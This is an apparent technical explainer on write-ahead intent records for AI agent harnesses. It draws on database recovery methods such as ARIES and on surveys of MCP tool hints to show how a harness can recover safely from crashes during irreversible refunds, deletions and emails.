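# Write-ahead intent records for irreversible AI agent operations

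## What goes wrong when an AI agent is interrupted during an irreversible action?

A write-ahead intent record is a durable entry that a program writes before an AI agent acts, stating exactly what the agent is about to do. The idea comes from databases, which have long kept such logs to recover from crashes. Agents need something similar because they now move money, delete data and send messages, while the programs that run them can crash, time out or lose their network connections. If that happens during an irreversible action, somebody has to find out whether the action took place, and ordinary logs often don't show this.

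### The agent loop and its side effects

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls and keeps its state. The harness sends the model the task and a history of what has happened so far. The model replies with text, which may contain a tool call that names an operation and gives its arguments, such as a refund with a customer number and an amount. If it does, the harness sends a request to the provider (the outside service that does the work, such as a payment company), waits for the reply, adds it to the history and asks the model for the next step. This loop ends when the model replies with an answer instead of a tool call.

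*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe et al., 2026), a Meta paper that presents a design for more reliable agents, notes that an action can also be a program that the model writes on the spot and the harness runs. In that case nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do.

A side effect is a change that a tool call makes in the world outside the agent's own memory. Looking up a balance has no side effect, while charging a card or opening a support ticket does. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's epistemic state (its context and beliefs) from the world state. The harness can always roll back the epistemic state by cutting the context short, but it can roll back the world state only partly, depending on the action. If a harness restores a crashed agent to the moment before it issued a refund, the agent will have no record of the refund, even though the money is already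 in the customer's bank account.

### Irreversible is not the same as destructive

An irreversible action is one whose side effect nobody can fully undo with the means available afterwards. It is easily confused with a destructive action, which removes or overwrites something. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets a tool's publisher attach hints to it. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains these hints by contrasting destructive changes with additive ones, regardless of whether anyone can reverse them.

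Whether an action is destructive doesn't determine whether it can be undone. Sending an email only adds a message to someone's inbox, but nobody can undo it once the recipient has read the message. Deleting a file from a store that keeps old versions is destructive, but a single command may restore the file.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes based only on recovery: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost), hard to recover, and irreversible. An action is restorable only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. The email fails the last condition, which a backup can't fix.

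The researchers also translated MCP's hints into their classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their own label for 118. Ten tools that they label irreversible carried a read-only hint. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and when one of the researchers reviewed a sample, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft exactly. So the comparison is weak evidence about how often the hints are wrong. It's better evidence that MCP's hint vocabulary is too small, since no combination of hints translates into "compensable".

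Publishers also leave much of this vocabulary unused. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, surveyed 98,291 tools on public MCP servers. Just 12.9% of the tools carried an applicable destructive hint, which has meaning only for tools that aren't read-only.

A reversible action can also become irreversible over time. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a colleague then changed a different paragraph, and the harness restored its saved copy of the original. In all four variants of the test, the restore removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work.

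### An account to close

Suppose a customer asks a company to close their account, and the company gives the job to an agent. The agent must make three tool calls to refund 120 euros through a payment company, delete 5,000 files from a cloud storage service, and send a confirmation email. The deletion tool sends the storage service one request per file and returns a result when it reaches the end of the list.

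All three actions are irreversible, for different reasons. The agent can't take the 120 euros back from the customer's bank account, so the company would have to ask for the money. The deleted files can't be recovered because the storage service in this example keeps no old versions and the company has no backup; either would have made the deletion reversible. The email disclosed information, which the company can't undo.

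Suppose too that the harness logs each tool call when it returns, which is natural because the entry can then include the result. Before that entry is written, the request leaves the harness (dispatch), the provider does the work, and the reply travels back. The harness process can die at any point along the way, before it has recorded anything about the call.

| Where the harness dies | What has happened in the world | What the log contains |
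|---|---|---|
| Before dispatch of the refund | Nothing | Nothing |
| After dispatch, but the request never reaches the payment company | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the payment company pays, before the log entry | The customer has 120 euros | Nothing |
| After the refund's entry, before the first deletion | Refund paid | Refund |
| Partway through the deletion | Refund paid; 3,200 files gone, 1,800 left | Refund |
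| After the last deletion, before the log entry | Refund paid; all files gone | Refund |
| After the deletion's entry, before the email | Refund paid; all files gone | Refund, deletion |
| After the email goes out, before the log entry | Everything done | Refund, deletion |
| After the email's entry | Everything done | Refund, deletion, email |

The log has only four possible states, so it can't distinguish between the thousands of states the world could be in. If the log contains only the refund, anywhere from zero to 5,000 files may have been deleted. Balakrishnan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a half-migrated database, where the machine fails in the middle of an action and leaves the system in a state that nobody designed.

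This can also happen while the harness is still running. If the payment company makes the payment but its reply is lost on the network, the harness will eventually stop waiting and log a timeout, which looks like a failure even though the money has moved.

### What happens on restart

If the payment company has paid a refund but the log is empty, a new process that starts and reads the log has no record of the payment, so the model reasonably proposes a refund. The customer is refunded twice and ends up with 240 euros.

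The trouble here is a gap between what happened and what the harness has evidence for. Trofimov and Novikov build their analysis on that separation. In the world, a payment either took place or didn't. "Unknown" describes only the position of the program that sent the request. They work through the case of an agent that pays an invoice and gets no acknowledgment, and find three ways to go wrong:

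- The agent pays again, and the invoice may end up paid twice.
- The agent assumes the payment worked and carries on, and the invoice may never be paid.
- The agent asks for a refund to be safe, and may receive money back for a payment that never happened.

Waiting or asking the provider creates none of these errors, though it only helps if the provider has some way to answer.

A log written only after the action leaves the agent in a worse position than the one they describe. Their program at least has an observation marked "unknown", while the restarted harness in the account example has no record of the action and so no sign that its outcome needs checking.

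A more capable model may not be able to work out what happened. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) explains that if two situations call for different actions but look identical through the interface, further reasoning alone can't guarantee the right choice. For example, the log is empty whether a refund was never sent or has already arrived. A good model might think to check with the payment company before paying, which would help because it would provide new evidence.

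Having the model save summaries to its own memory for later runs to read, such as "sent the email", doesn't solve the problem, though some teams do this. Like the log, a summary written after the call will be missing if the agent is interrupted before writing it. *Your Agent Needs a Write-Ahead Log* points out that a later run also can't tell whether "invoice already sent" is a durable fact, a stale summary or a guess from a failed run.

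Developers can test for this failure directly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends picking the step with the most dangerous external effect and killing the worker after the effect succeeds but before the completion record is safely stored. On recovery, the run should return the result it recorded earlier, converge on the same external state, or stop and report that the state is unknown. With only an after-the-fact log, the refund fails this test because the harness has no earlier result to return and nothing in the log would prompt it to stop and report.

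### Why tracing tools have the same blind spot

Many companies already run tracing tools, which time each operation inside a program, but if the refund is interrupted before it ends, the trace usually won't show that it started.

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for this kind of monitoring. Its basic unit is the span, which the *Tracing API* defines as a single operation with a name, a start time, an end time and other details. Developers are responsible for ending every span they create. OpenTelemetry also has conventions for generative AI, in which each call to a model produces a span, although the database company Greptime (2026) warned in May that attribute names and structures might still change.

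When the refund begins, the harness holds its span in memory, including the start time. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for the libraries that record spans, requires two built-in processors that pass spans on for export, and both handle only finished spans. If the harness process stops running during the refund, the span never finishes and is lost with the rest of the process's memory.

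Finished spans can also be lost. By default, the batching processor waits up to five seconds between exports. If the refund returns successfully and the harness crashes two seconds into the deletion, the trace may lack both operations and so contain less than the simple log. The other built-in processor avoids this delay by exporting each span as soon as it ends. The batching processor also drops spans once its queue holds 2,048, and operators can choose to keep only a sample of traces. These behaviors are sensible for measuring performance, where losing a few spans matters little.

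Some developers have worked around the export rule. Newberg (2024), the technology chief of the mobile monitoring company Embrace, calls the rule a blind spot and describes customers whose apps crashed because the phone's operating system killed them during a large upload. Embrace copies spans that are still open and sends the copies separately, without an end time. When the app next starts after a crash, Embrace's software turns the copies into failed spans, so developers can see which operations were under way. For a refund, "failed" could be badly misleading, because the payment company may have completed the refund despite the crash. G-Research offers an extension for the .NET version of OpenTelemetry that also supports partial spans.

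A developer could also write a custom processor that saves the start of the refund to disk, using the specification's hook that runs when a span starts. But the specification advises that this hook should not block or throw exceptions. That conflicts with what the refund requires, since it must wait until the record is safely on disk and must not go ahead if the write fails.

OpenTelemetry's more recent *Deprecating Span Events API* helps a little by telling developers to write new events as separate log entries linked to a span, instead of attaching them to the span itself. An event such as "refund starting" can then be sent without waiting for a span that may never end. However, this doesn't guarantee that the event will reach durable storage before the request reaches the payment company.

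### Writing the entry first

Before sending a request, the harness writes an intent record to durable storage, for example that it is about to refund 120 euros to a particular customer, and waits for that write to succeed. After sending the request, it adds an outcome record with whatever it has learned of the result. If the harness dies in between, the next process finds an intent with no outcome and can ask the payment company about that specific refund. LogAct similarly requires the system to durably append each intended action to a shared log before the agent executes it. The record does not itself prevent a bad action, so if the agent has picked the wrong customer, the harness will record that it is about to delete the wrong 5,000 files and then delete them. LogAct can stop a bad action only because separate components, which Balakrishnan and colleagues call voters, examine each logged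 intention and can reject it before anything runs.

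## How does write-ahead logging work in databases, and what carries over to agents?

Databases have long had a version of the account-closing problem. Moving money from one account to another takes two changes, and the power can fail between them. A database therefore groups these changes into a transaction and guarantees that either all of them survive a crash or none do.

This is hard because of how databases store data. Data sits on disk in blocks called pages. To change a value, the database loads its page into memory, changes that copy, and writes it back later. If memory runs short, it may write the page back before the transaction has finished. A crash can therefore leave the disk missing changes from a finished transaction, or containing changes from an unfinished one.

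### The write-ahead rule

Write-ahead logging deals with both problems by recording each change in a log entry that must reach durable storage before the changed page replaces the old one on disk. Stanford CS145's course notes *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* explain why the order matters. If the page reached the disk first and a crash destroyed the log entry, the disk would contain an unrecorded change that recovery could not reverse. If the log entry arrives first, recovery can still make the change or drop it. The rule also adds little overhead, because appending to one file is much faster than updating pages scattered across a disk.

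*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method based on this rule. IBM implemented the method to varying degrees in DB2 and other products. Each log entry gets a log sequence number (LSN) higher than the last. When the database changes a page, it stamps the page with the LSN of the entry describing the change, which shows which logged changes the page already contains.

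A log entry usually holds redo information, for making the change again, and undo information, for reversing it. The redo information can be the value after the change, and the undo information the value before it (the before-image). Either can instead be an operation, such as "add 5 to this field". Each entry also points to the previous entry from the same transaction.

A commit record marks the end of a successful transaction. The database treats the transaction as complete only once this record and all the transaction's earlier log entries are in durable storage. It can write the changed pages there later.

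### Recovering from a crash

Suppose transaction T1 moves 120 euros from account A to account B, while transaction T2 moves 50 euros from account C to account D. Each account has its own page. The power fails after T2 has changed both of its accounts but before it commits, when the log on disk looks like this:

| LSN | Transaction | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | A changes from 500 to 380 |
| 2 | T2 | C changes from 200 to 150 |
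| 3 | T1 | B changes from 100 to 220 |
| 4 | T1 | Commit |
| 5 | T2 | D changes from 40 to 90 |

The database had written only one of the four changed pages, C's, back to disk. The disk therefore contains half of the unfinished transfer and none of the finished one, and the four balances add up to 790 euros instead of 840.

ARIES repairs this in three passes over the log. The first, the analysis pass, reads from the last checkpoint to the end. In ARIES, a checkpoint is a log entry that lists the transactions in progress and the pages whose latest changes may not be on disk. It's much smaller than an agent's checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's state. If the last checkpoint came just before entry 1 and listed nothing, the analysis pass finds that T1 committed, that T2 didn't, and that changes from entry 1 onwards may be missing from the disk.

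The redo pass then goes forward from entry 1 and compares each entry's LSN with the one stamped on the page. The pages for A, B and D have older LSNs, so the database makes those changes again. C's page already has LSN 2, so the database skips that change. Redo even restores the change to D, although T2 never committed. Mohan and colleagues call this repeating history. It returns the database to its state at the moment of the crash, so the next pass can reverse changes without first checking whether each one is there.

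The undo pass works backwards through the unfinished transaction. It sets D back to 40 and then C back to 200.

| Account | On disk after the crash | After redo | After undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 380 | 380 |
| B | 100 | 220 | 220 |
| C | 150 | 150 | 200 |
| D | 40 | 90 | 40 |

The power can also fail during recovery, so ARIES logs its own repairs. When it sets D back to 40, it writes entry 6, a compensation log record, which describes the repair and points to entry 2 as the next change to undo. Suppose the power fails again right after entry 6 reaches the disk. The next recovery repeats history, including the repair in entry 6, then follows the pointer to entry 2 and sets C back to 200, without undoing entry 5 a second time.

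Undoing entry 5 twice would do no harm if the log stored the old value, since D would be set to 40 both times. But if the log recorded "add 50", a second undo would subtract 50 again and leave D at −10. Mohan and colleagues report that several commercial systems of the time did undo the same change more than once, and that some also undid their own repairs, causing severe problems for customers. ARIES writes at most one compensation record for each change, however often recovery fails.

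A harness that cleans up after a crash should log its cleanup steps too. Asking a customer to return a duplicate refund, for example, is a new action, and a second crash could make the harness ask twice unless it has logged the request.

### Deleted files and intent logs

Even ARIES doesn't try to undo a file erasure, because that would require a copy of the file's complete contents in the log. Instead, the database postpones the erasure until the transaction is certain to commit and lists it in the log as a pending action. If the system crashes after the commit but before it has erased every file, the redo pass erases the rest.

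File systems handle long operations in a similar way. XFS, a Linux file system, splits them into chains of small transactions. *XFS Logging Design*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives the example of freeing a file's disk space, where XFS can free only two stretches at a time. Only the individual transactions are all-or-nothing, so a crash partway through the chain can leave the work half done. For a long operation that must finish, XFS therefore logs an intent, which lets recovery complete the remaining work. It later logs a matching "done" entry to show that recovery has nothing to redo.

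This closely resembles the agent's problem with 5,000 files, of which 3,200 are gone. But XFS has a big advantage because it controls the disk, so it can check how far the operation got and finish it without outside input.

The intent log in OpenZFS, another file system, instead records changes that a program has already made to files in memory. When the program asks for a file to be saved durably, OpenZFS writes the relevant entries to disk. After a crash, it replays them.

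*Why fsync() on OpenZFS can't fail, and what happens when it does* (Norris, 2024) describes how this guarantee broke. Disks keep recent writes in their own cache, and OpenZFS ignored errors from the command that empties it. When Norris and his colleagues cut the power to five disks in a fourteen-disk group while a program was saving files, 46,185 files survived intact, but another 100 that OpenZFS had reported as safely stored were missing. A harness that waits for its intent record to reach the disk depends on the same kind of report.

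### The output commit problem

All of these repairs happen inside one system. Rolling a program back doesn't retrieve anything it has already sent outside. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has dispensed.

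Suppose a program receives a message, dispenses 120 euros because of it, and then crashes. If it hadn't saved the message, it may restart in a state where the message never arrived, with no record of why the customer has the cash. Preventing this is known as the output commit problem, which Elnozahy and colleagues trace to Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini (1985). Before a system sends any output to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later.

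With several programs, this can mean waiting for another program's log. Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes two programs, the second of which has something to print. The second program has logged its own incoming messages, but one of them depends on a message that the first program received and hasn't logged yet. The system holds the print job until that message is in durable storage too.

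Elnozahy and colleagues distinguish several ways of logging. In pessimistic logging, a program waits until an unpredictable event is saved to durable storage before anyone else can see the event's effects. Optimistic logging lets the program continue while entries are saved in the background, which is faster but makes recovery more complicated. An intent record applies pessimistic logging at the point where a request leaves the harness.

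For an agent, the main unpredictable event is the model's reply. If the harness saves only the refund request, it can recover what it sent but not the reasoning in the reply. It also needs to save what the model read, such as the customer's message, because the customer may not send it again.

Saving all this before dispatch preserves the reason for the refund but doesn't show whether the refund went through, because the log looks the same whether the harness crashes just before sending the request or just after. Strom and Yemini address the equivalent problem between cooperating programs by numbering the messages, so that the receiver can spot a gap or discard a duplicate, but a printer can't do this. If the outside device is a database that supports it, the system in their patent can send work early and then tell the database to commit or abort it.

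### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent's harness can adopt the write-ahead rule almost unchanged. But a log entry in ARIES is useful mainly because of what recovery can do with it, and recovery can do much less with an agent's log entries.

Because a database controls its own data, redo can check the log number stamped on a page to determine whether a change is already there. A payment company doesn't record the harness's log number on the customer's account unless its interface has a field for it, so a restarted harness can't determine on its own whether a refund went through.

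Other people can also change the data an agent works on. Databases use locks to keep transactions from overwriting each other's unfinished work. An agent editing a shared document often has no such protection, which is why restoring a file in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment erased a colleague's paragraph.

A database also knows the form of every change, so it can log how to reverse it. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents break this assumption because their actions can be arbitrary code. If a model writes a script that renames some files, calls an outside service and deletes a database table, the harness can save the script, but the script doesn't contain the deleted table. This objection is strongest for agents that write their own programs. A refund tool takes a customer number and an amount, and its developer can decide in advance what to do if a refund was a mistake. A company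 can therefore avoid part of the problem by giving its agent a fixed set of tools, though this limits what the agent can do.

Database redo applies exactly the change in the log, whereas an agent restored to an earlier point queries the model again and may get a different request. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. They saved a checkpoint just before a transfer and restored the agent to it after the transfer went through. The agent paid twice in all ten trials, compared with none of ten trials without a restore. The bank checked for duplicates, but the agent had made up a new reference number, so the second payment looked like a new one.

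Zheng and colleagues blame the variability of language models, which can produce different text even at the setting meant to make them repeatable. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because an ordinary program that picked a new random reference after restarting would also have paid twice. But it does show that restoring an agent's memory is dangerous when the harness keeps no separate record of what the agent has sent.

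A harness can get around the model's variability by saving the exact request and resending it, but resending a refund request can still produce a second refund. Redo is safe in a database because the database uses the stamp on the page to avoid applying the same change twice. A harness needs an equivalent from the provider before it can safely repeat a request.

Balakrishnan and colleagues consider three other classical ways to recover from failure. In a replicated state machine, several computers run the same commands in the same order, each on its own copy of the data, so one can take over if another fails. A system with checkpoints periodically saves its state and reloads the latest copy after a crash. Durable workflow systems, such as Temporal and Restate, save the result of each unpredictable step and reuse it during recovery instead of rerunning the step. The table below summarizes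 their objections to using each for agents.

| Method | What it needs | Why agents are a poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Write-ahead log | Changes with a known structure, and a way to redo or undo them | Actions may be arbitrary code |
| Replicated state machine | A complete private copy of the data, and commands that always give the same result | The data sits with outside services, and the model's replies vary |
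| Checkpoints | State that the system can save and reload | Nobody can save and reload the outside world |
| Durable workflow | Steps and compensating actions that a developer defined in advance | The model chooses the steps as it goes, and many have no predefined undo |

The objection to durable workflows seems only partly right. If such a system can save the result of any unpredictable step, it can save the model's choice of what to do next and follow the same path during recovery. Balakrishnan and colleagues do much the same themselves, logging every model reply so that a restarted agent can rebuild its conversation exactly without asking the model again. The missing undo is a more serious obstacle, because replay can't take back an email.

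They don't extend this replay to actions in the outside world. For those, they aim for at-most-once execution, which accepts that an action may be left undone in order to avoid doing it twice. In the account example, a harness that found an intent to refund 120 euros with no recorded outcome would not resend the request on its own. The customer might have to wait for the money until the agent or an employee had checked with the payment company.

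## Which agent actions need a record in advance?

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls during a task, and a harness gains little from writing an intent record before each balance lookup. Irreversibility alone is a poor test of which actions need a record, because some irreversible actions are safe to repeat. In the account example, the refund and the deletion are both irreversible. If the harness crashes partway through the deletion, a new process can resend all 5,000 delete requests to remove the remaining 1,800 files. If it resends the refund, the customer may be paid twice.

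### Five properties of an operation

Trofimov and Novikov describe operations by five separate properties, which they argue don't fit on a single scale from reversible to irreversible.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file is idempotent, but adding one to a counter isn't. Idempotency has mattered more since July 2026, when the Model Context Protocol (MCP) stopped letting clients resume a broken reply stream. MCP's *Key Changes* (2026) tells a client that loses a reply this way to send the request again with a new ID. The server can't recognize the repeat from that ID, so repeating the call is safe only if the tool is idempotent or has another way to detect duplicates.

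An operation is invertible if another operation can restore the earlier state exactly. Subtracting one from a counter undoes adding one, but undoing a file deletion requires a copy of the file.

Control over release means the harness can hold back an effect, or keep it provisional, until the rest of the task is settled. A hotel that offers an expiring hold on a room gives the agent this control. An agent negotiating a price has much less, because it has to send an offer to learn how the other side will react.

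A deterministic operation, such as setting a support ticket to "closed", does the same thing each time it starts from the same state. But if a tool asks a language model to write an apology and then emails it, a retry may send the customer a second, different apology.

Two operations commute if their order doesn't matter. Two additions to a counter commute, but two edits that replace the same paragraph don't. Whether two operations commute can depend on circumstances. Two withdrawals of 60 euros commute if the account holds 200 euros, but not if it holds only 100, because the first withdrawal blocks the second.

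| Action | Idempotent? | Invertible? | Does it commute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file that has no backup | Yes | No | Not with an upload under the same name |
| Add one to a counter | No | Yes | Yes, with other additions |
| Change a customer's address | Yes | Only if someone saved the old address | Not with another change of address |
| Refund a customer | No | No | Yes, with other refunds, if the funds cover them all |

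Repeating the deletion in the first row is not always safe. If a colleague uploads a new file under the same name before the harness restarts, the second attempt will delete the new file.

The vocabulary varies between papers. *Revisable by Design* uses "idempotent" for actions that don't change the world at all, so deleting a file would not count.

### Labels from the company that runs the agent

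The company can label each tool itself. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents, and grades most of them by how hard they are to undo. Moving funds and filing regulatory reports are irreversible, while drafting an email for a person to send is fully reversible. Each agent has lists of permitted and prohibited classes.

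An automatic check can use labels like these. In Waghmare and Sufi's system, the harness by default asks a person before any call that is compensable, hard to recover or irreversible. The check covers compensable actions because they can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for them.

Hand-written labels can be wrong. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that write their own tools, reduces this risk by having the harness base each tool's label on the hardest-to-undo kind of effect the tool can have. A developer may label a tool as harder to undo than this, but not easier, and the harness won't start if a tool breaks this rule. The harness treats any kind of effect missing from its registry of effects as irreversible. A mistake in a tool's own label can therefore only make the harness more careful, but a mistake in the registry could still make it too lax.

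### Hints from the tool's publisher

A company that connects its agent to other people's tools has to rely partly on the publishers to describe what those tools do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers four hints for this, which its *Class ToolAnnotations* defines as follows.

| Hint | Meaning if true | What to assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
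| `destructiveHint` | The tool can make destructive changes, not only additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside entities, such as websites | True |

The defaults are cautious, since a tool without hints counts as one that may destroy data and isn't safe to repeat. But only one of the five properties, idempotence, has its own hint. The hints are also optional, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server.

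Trofimov and Novikov surveyed how publishers use the hints in 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers. On 27 July 2026 they took a snapshot of MCP's official registry and asked each remote server in it to list its tools, without calling any of them. At least one hint was present in 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 44,227 of the tools (45.0%), all with the four hints filled in. Without Pipeworx, only 52.8% of tools had any hint.

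Publishers set the destructive hint on 65.8% of all tools, but it applied to only 12.9% because most of the tools with the hint were read-only. They declared 3.1% of all tools destructive. Without Pipeworx, the last two figures are almost the same, at 11.7% and 3.2%. The census doesn't cover servers that run only on a user's own computer, which make up about half of the registry.

The 3.1% doesn't mean that destructive tools are rare. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of tools from 1,000 repositories in the same registry. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 70% of such tools have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step, though the sample leaves a range of 43% to 88%.

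### Working it out from the tool or the call

A harness could instead guess whether a tool is destructive from its name, description and code. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that did this with fixed rules, such as looking for verbs that suggest deletion. In 40 repositories where they listed every tool, the program missed 83% of the destructive tools.

A language model might interpret the descriptions better, but the descriptions can be wrong too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found mismatches in 9.93%. Many of these descriptions overstated what the tool does, which matters little here. The danger is a tool that makes changes its description omits. In one example from the paper, a tool described as searching for files by name first opens the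 folder's permissions to everyone.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for a way to undo each call before allowing it. For each tool that changes something, a person first writes down which of five cases applies:

- another operation reverses it exactly;
- it is reversible while some condition holds;
- another operation compensates for it at a loss;
- it uses something up for good;
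- it has an outside effect, such as an email.

When the agent proposes a call, POLAR checks these entries against the current state of the database and tries to assemble a sequence of undo steps. A step in the first two cases scores *w*, the author's confidence in the entry between 0 and 1, or zero if a required condition doesn't hold. A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee. The last two cases score zero. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence.

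Suppose an agent wants to rebook a flight, and the author has given this action a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, so the call goes ahead. If the agent also proposes to email the customer a certificate, the email scores zero, which makes the whole sequence score zero.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, using six mostly small models. Average task scores improved in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. Four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but the two strongest models did worse there. On the shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers may legitimately request.

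The gains may also have little to do with finding undo steps. In one test on the airline tasks, the researchers kept only the entries for exact inverses. There were none for these tasks, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. POLAR also never tries out its undo steps, so a high score doesn't prove that recovery would work.

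This is weak evidence for using POLAR to block calls. An intent record could still include POLAR's undo steps, which would give a restarted harness a starting point for repairs without stopping a legitimate return. Kang and colleagues built a version that only logs its verdicts, but they don't report how it affected scores because their archived results conflict.

### Commands, cautious defaults and deadlines

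Shell commands are hard to label as reversible or irreversible because the same tool might list a folder in one call and erase it in the next. Generated code raises the same problem, and one script may have dozens of side effects. A harness can treat the whole script as one irreversible action and write a record before it runs, but after a crash that record won't show how far the script got.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) records intents below the level of the tool. Code that the agent writes must use the harness's own operations to reach files or outside services. The harness writes a durable intent before it first dispatches each protected operation, whichever tool or script requested it. The only exception is a read-only check that runs before certain Git operations. The resulting record is much more detailed, but it covers only effects that pass through the harness. Zhang doesn't claim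 that the system is a secure sandbox, and some MCP servers run as ordinary programs on the same computer, where they could change files directly.

The cautious defaults cause the opposite problem by flagging harmless calls. A weather lookup without hints counts as a possibly destructive action that isn't safe to repeat. If the harness crashes during the lookup, it may ask an employee to investigate a call that changed nothing. A database tool that can delete tables gets the same label even when it only reads a row, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) attaches hints to tools, not to individual calls. An MCP group is considering whether some hints should depend on the call. For now, a developer can correct the labels for the tools the company uses most.

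Some actions are reversible only until a deadline. If a hotel allows free cancellation until 18:00, a booking an agent makes at 17:50 is reversible for ten minutes. Kang and colleagues' second case covers this, but POLAR checks the condition when the agent proposes the call. If the harness then crashes and restarts at 18:30, the undo steps POLAR found are useless. *Revisable by Design* can't capture such a change either, because it fixes each task's reversibility ratio before the task starts.

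The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no hint for deadlines. For tools that create something temporary, such as a shopping basket, it suggests stating in the description how long the item lasts. A model can read that, but an ordinary program can't easily act on it, so the harness needs to save the deadline as an actual time when it makes the call.

### What to record

The narrowest policy is to write intent records only for calls to tools with a destructive label. This adds little overhead, but it would cover just 3.1% of the tools in the census. Even with correct labels, it would miss actions that only add something, because MCP's definition of destructive leaves them out. In the account example, the policy would cover the deletion, which the harness can usually repeat, but could miss the refund and the email, which it can't.

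The broadest sensible policy is to record every call that can change something. Such calls make up a large share of what agents do. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 public tools, in which tools that change their environment rose from 27% of usage to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Each record requires a write to durable storage before the call can go ahead.

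Recording too many actions does far less harm than asking for approval too often. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 applications that run agents, and in 60.7% of the pairs the tool would run without anyone approving it. If the applications asked about every tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. But they would also interrupt the user in 82.6% of pairs involving tools that only looked destructive, up from 32.5%. People who face that many questions may stop reading them. An unnecessary intent record can interrupt someone only if the harness crashes, and a missing one can't be written afterward.

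The better default is therefore to record every call except those the harness has good reason to treat as read-only. The five properties can then guide recovery, for example by letting the harness repeat an idempotent deletion but not a refund. A publisher's read-only hint isn't enough by itself, since Waghmare and Sufi found such hints on tools they considered irreversible. Where the provider allows it, a company can give its lookup tools read-only credentials. A mislabeled tool that tries to change the provider's data will then get an error instead of making an unrecorded change.

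## What does an intent record contain, and when is it written?

If the harness crashes after sending a refund, the next process may have only the intent record to work from. It has to find the refund at the payment company or resend the identical request, without calling the model to reconstruct the intended action. A line such as "refunding customer 8812" is too vague for either.

### The fields

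*Your Agent Needs a Write-Ahead Log* lists five things to save before a call that changes something: a step identifier, the tool and its normalized arguments, an idempotency key, the preconditions the agent observed, and the evidence it expects to find if the call succeeds. Normalizing puts the arguments into one standard form, so that 120 and 120.00 count as the same amount. Payments and deletions need a few more items. The table gives a full record for the 120-euro refund, with invented identifiers.

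| Field | Question it answers | Refund record |
|---|---|---|
| Operation identity | Which piece of work is this? | Closure of account 8812, step 1 |
| Tool | Which operation will run? | `refund_payment` at the payment company |
| Exact arguments | What will the request contain? | Payment P-301, 120.00 EUR, reason "account closed" |
| Target and its version | What will change, and what state was it in? | Payment P-301, version 7 |
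| Observed preconditions | What did the harness check beforehand? | P-301 has settled; refunds so far total 0.00 EUR |
| Authority or approval | Who allowed this? | Employee 17, for this exact request, once, until 15:00 |
| Idempotency key | How can the provider recognize a repeat? | `8812-closure-refund-1` |
| Before-image | Where is a copy of the old data? | None |
| Compensating action | What could offset a mistake? | Ask the customer to return the money |
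| Expected evidence | What would show that it worked? | One refund of 120.00 EUR on P-301, and no other |

The operation needs its own identity because, as *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) points out, two requests with the same arguments can be separate pieces of work. Suppose a company owes a customer 20 euros for each of two late parcels. If the harness identifies refunds by their arguments, it will treat the second as a repeat of the first and skip it.

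An operation may need several attempts, which should all carry the same identity. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) requires every later attempt to reuse the original key, contents and authority token unchanged. If the agent decides to refund 100 euros instead of 120, the harness has to start a new operation with a new record.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) ties each operation to a digest of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes. It also lists the operations that each one depends on. In the account example, the confirmation email would depend on the refund and the deletion, so the harness could hold the email back while the outcome of either was unknown.

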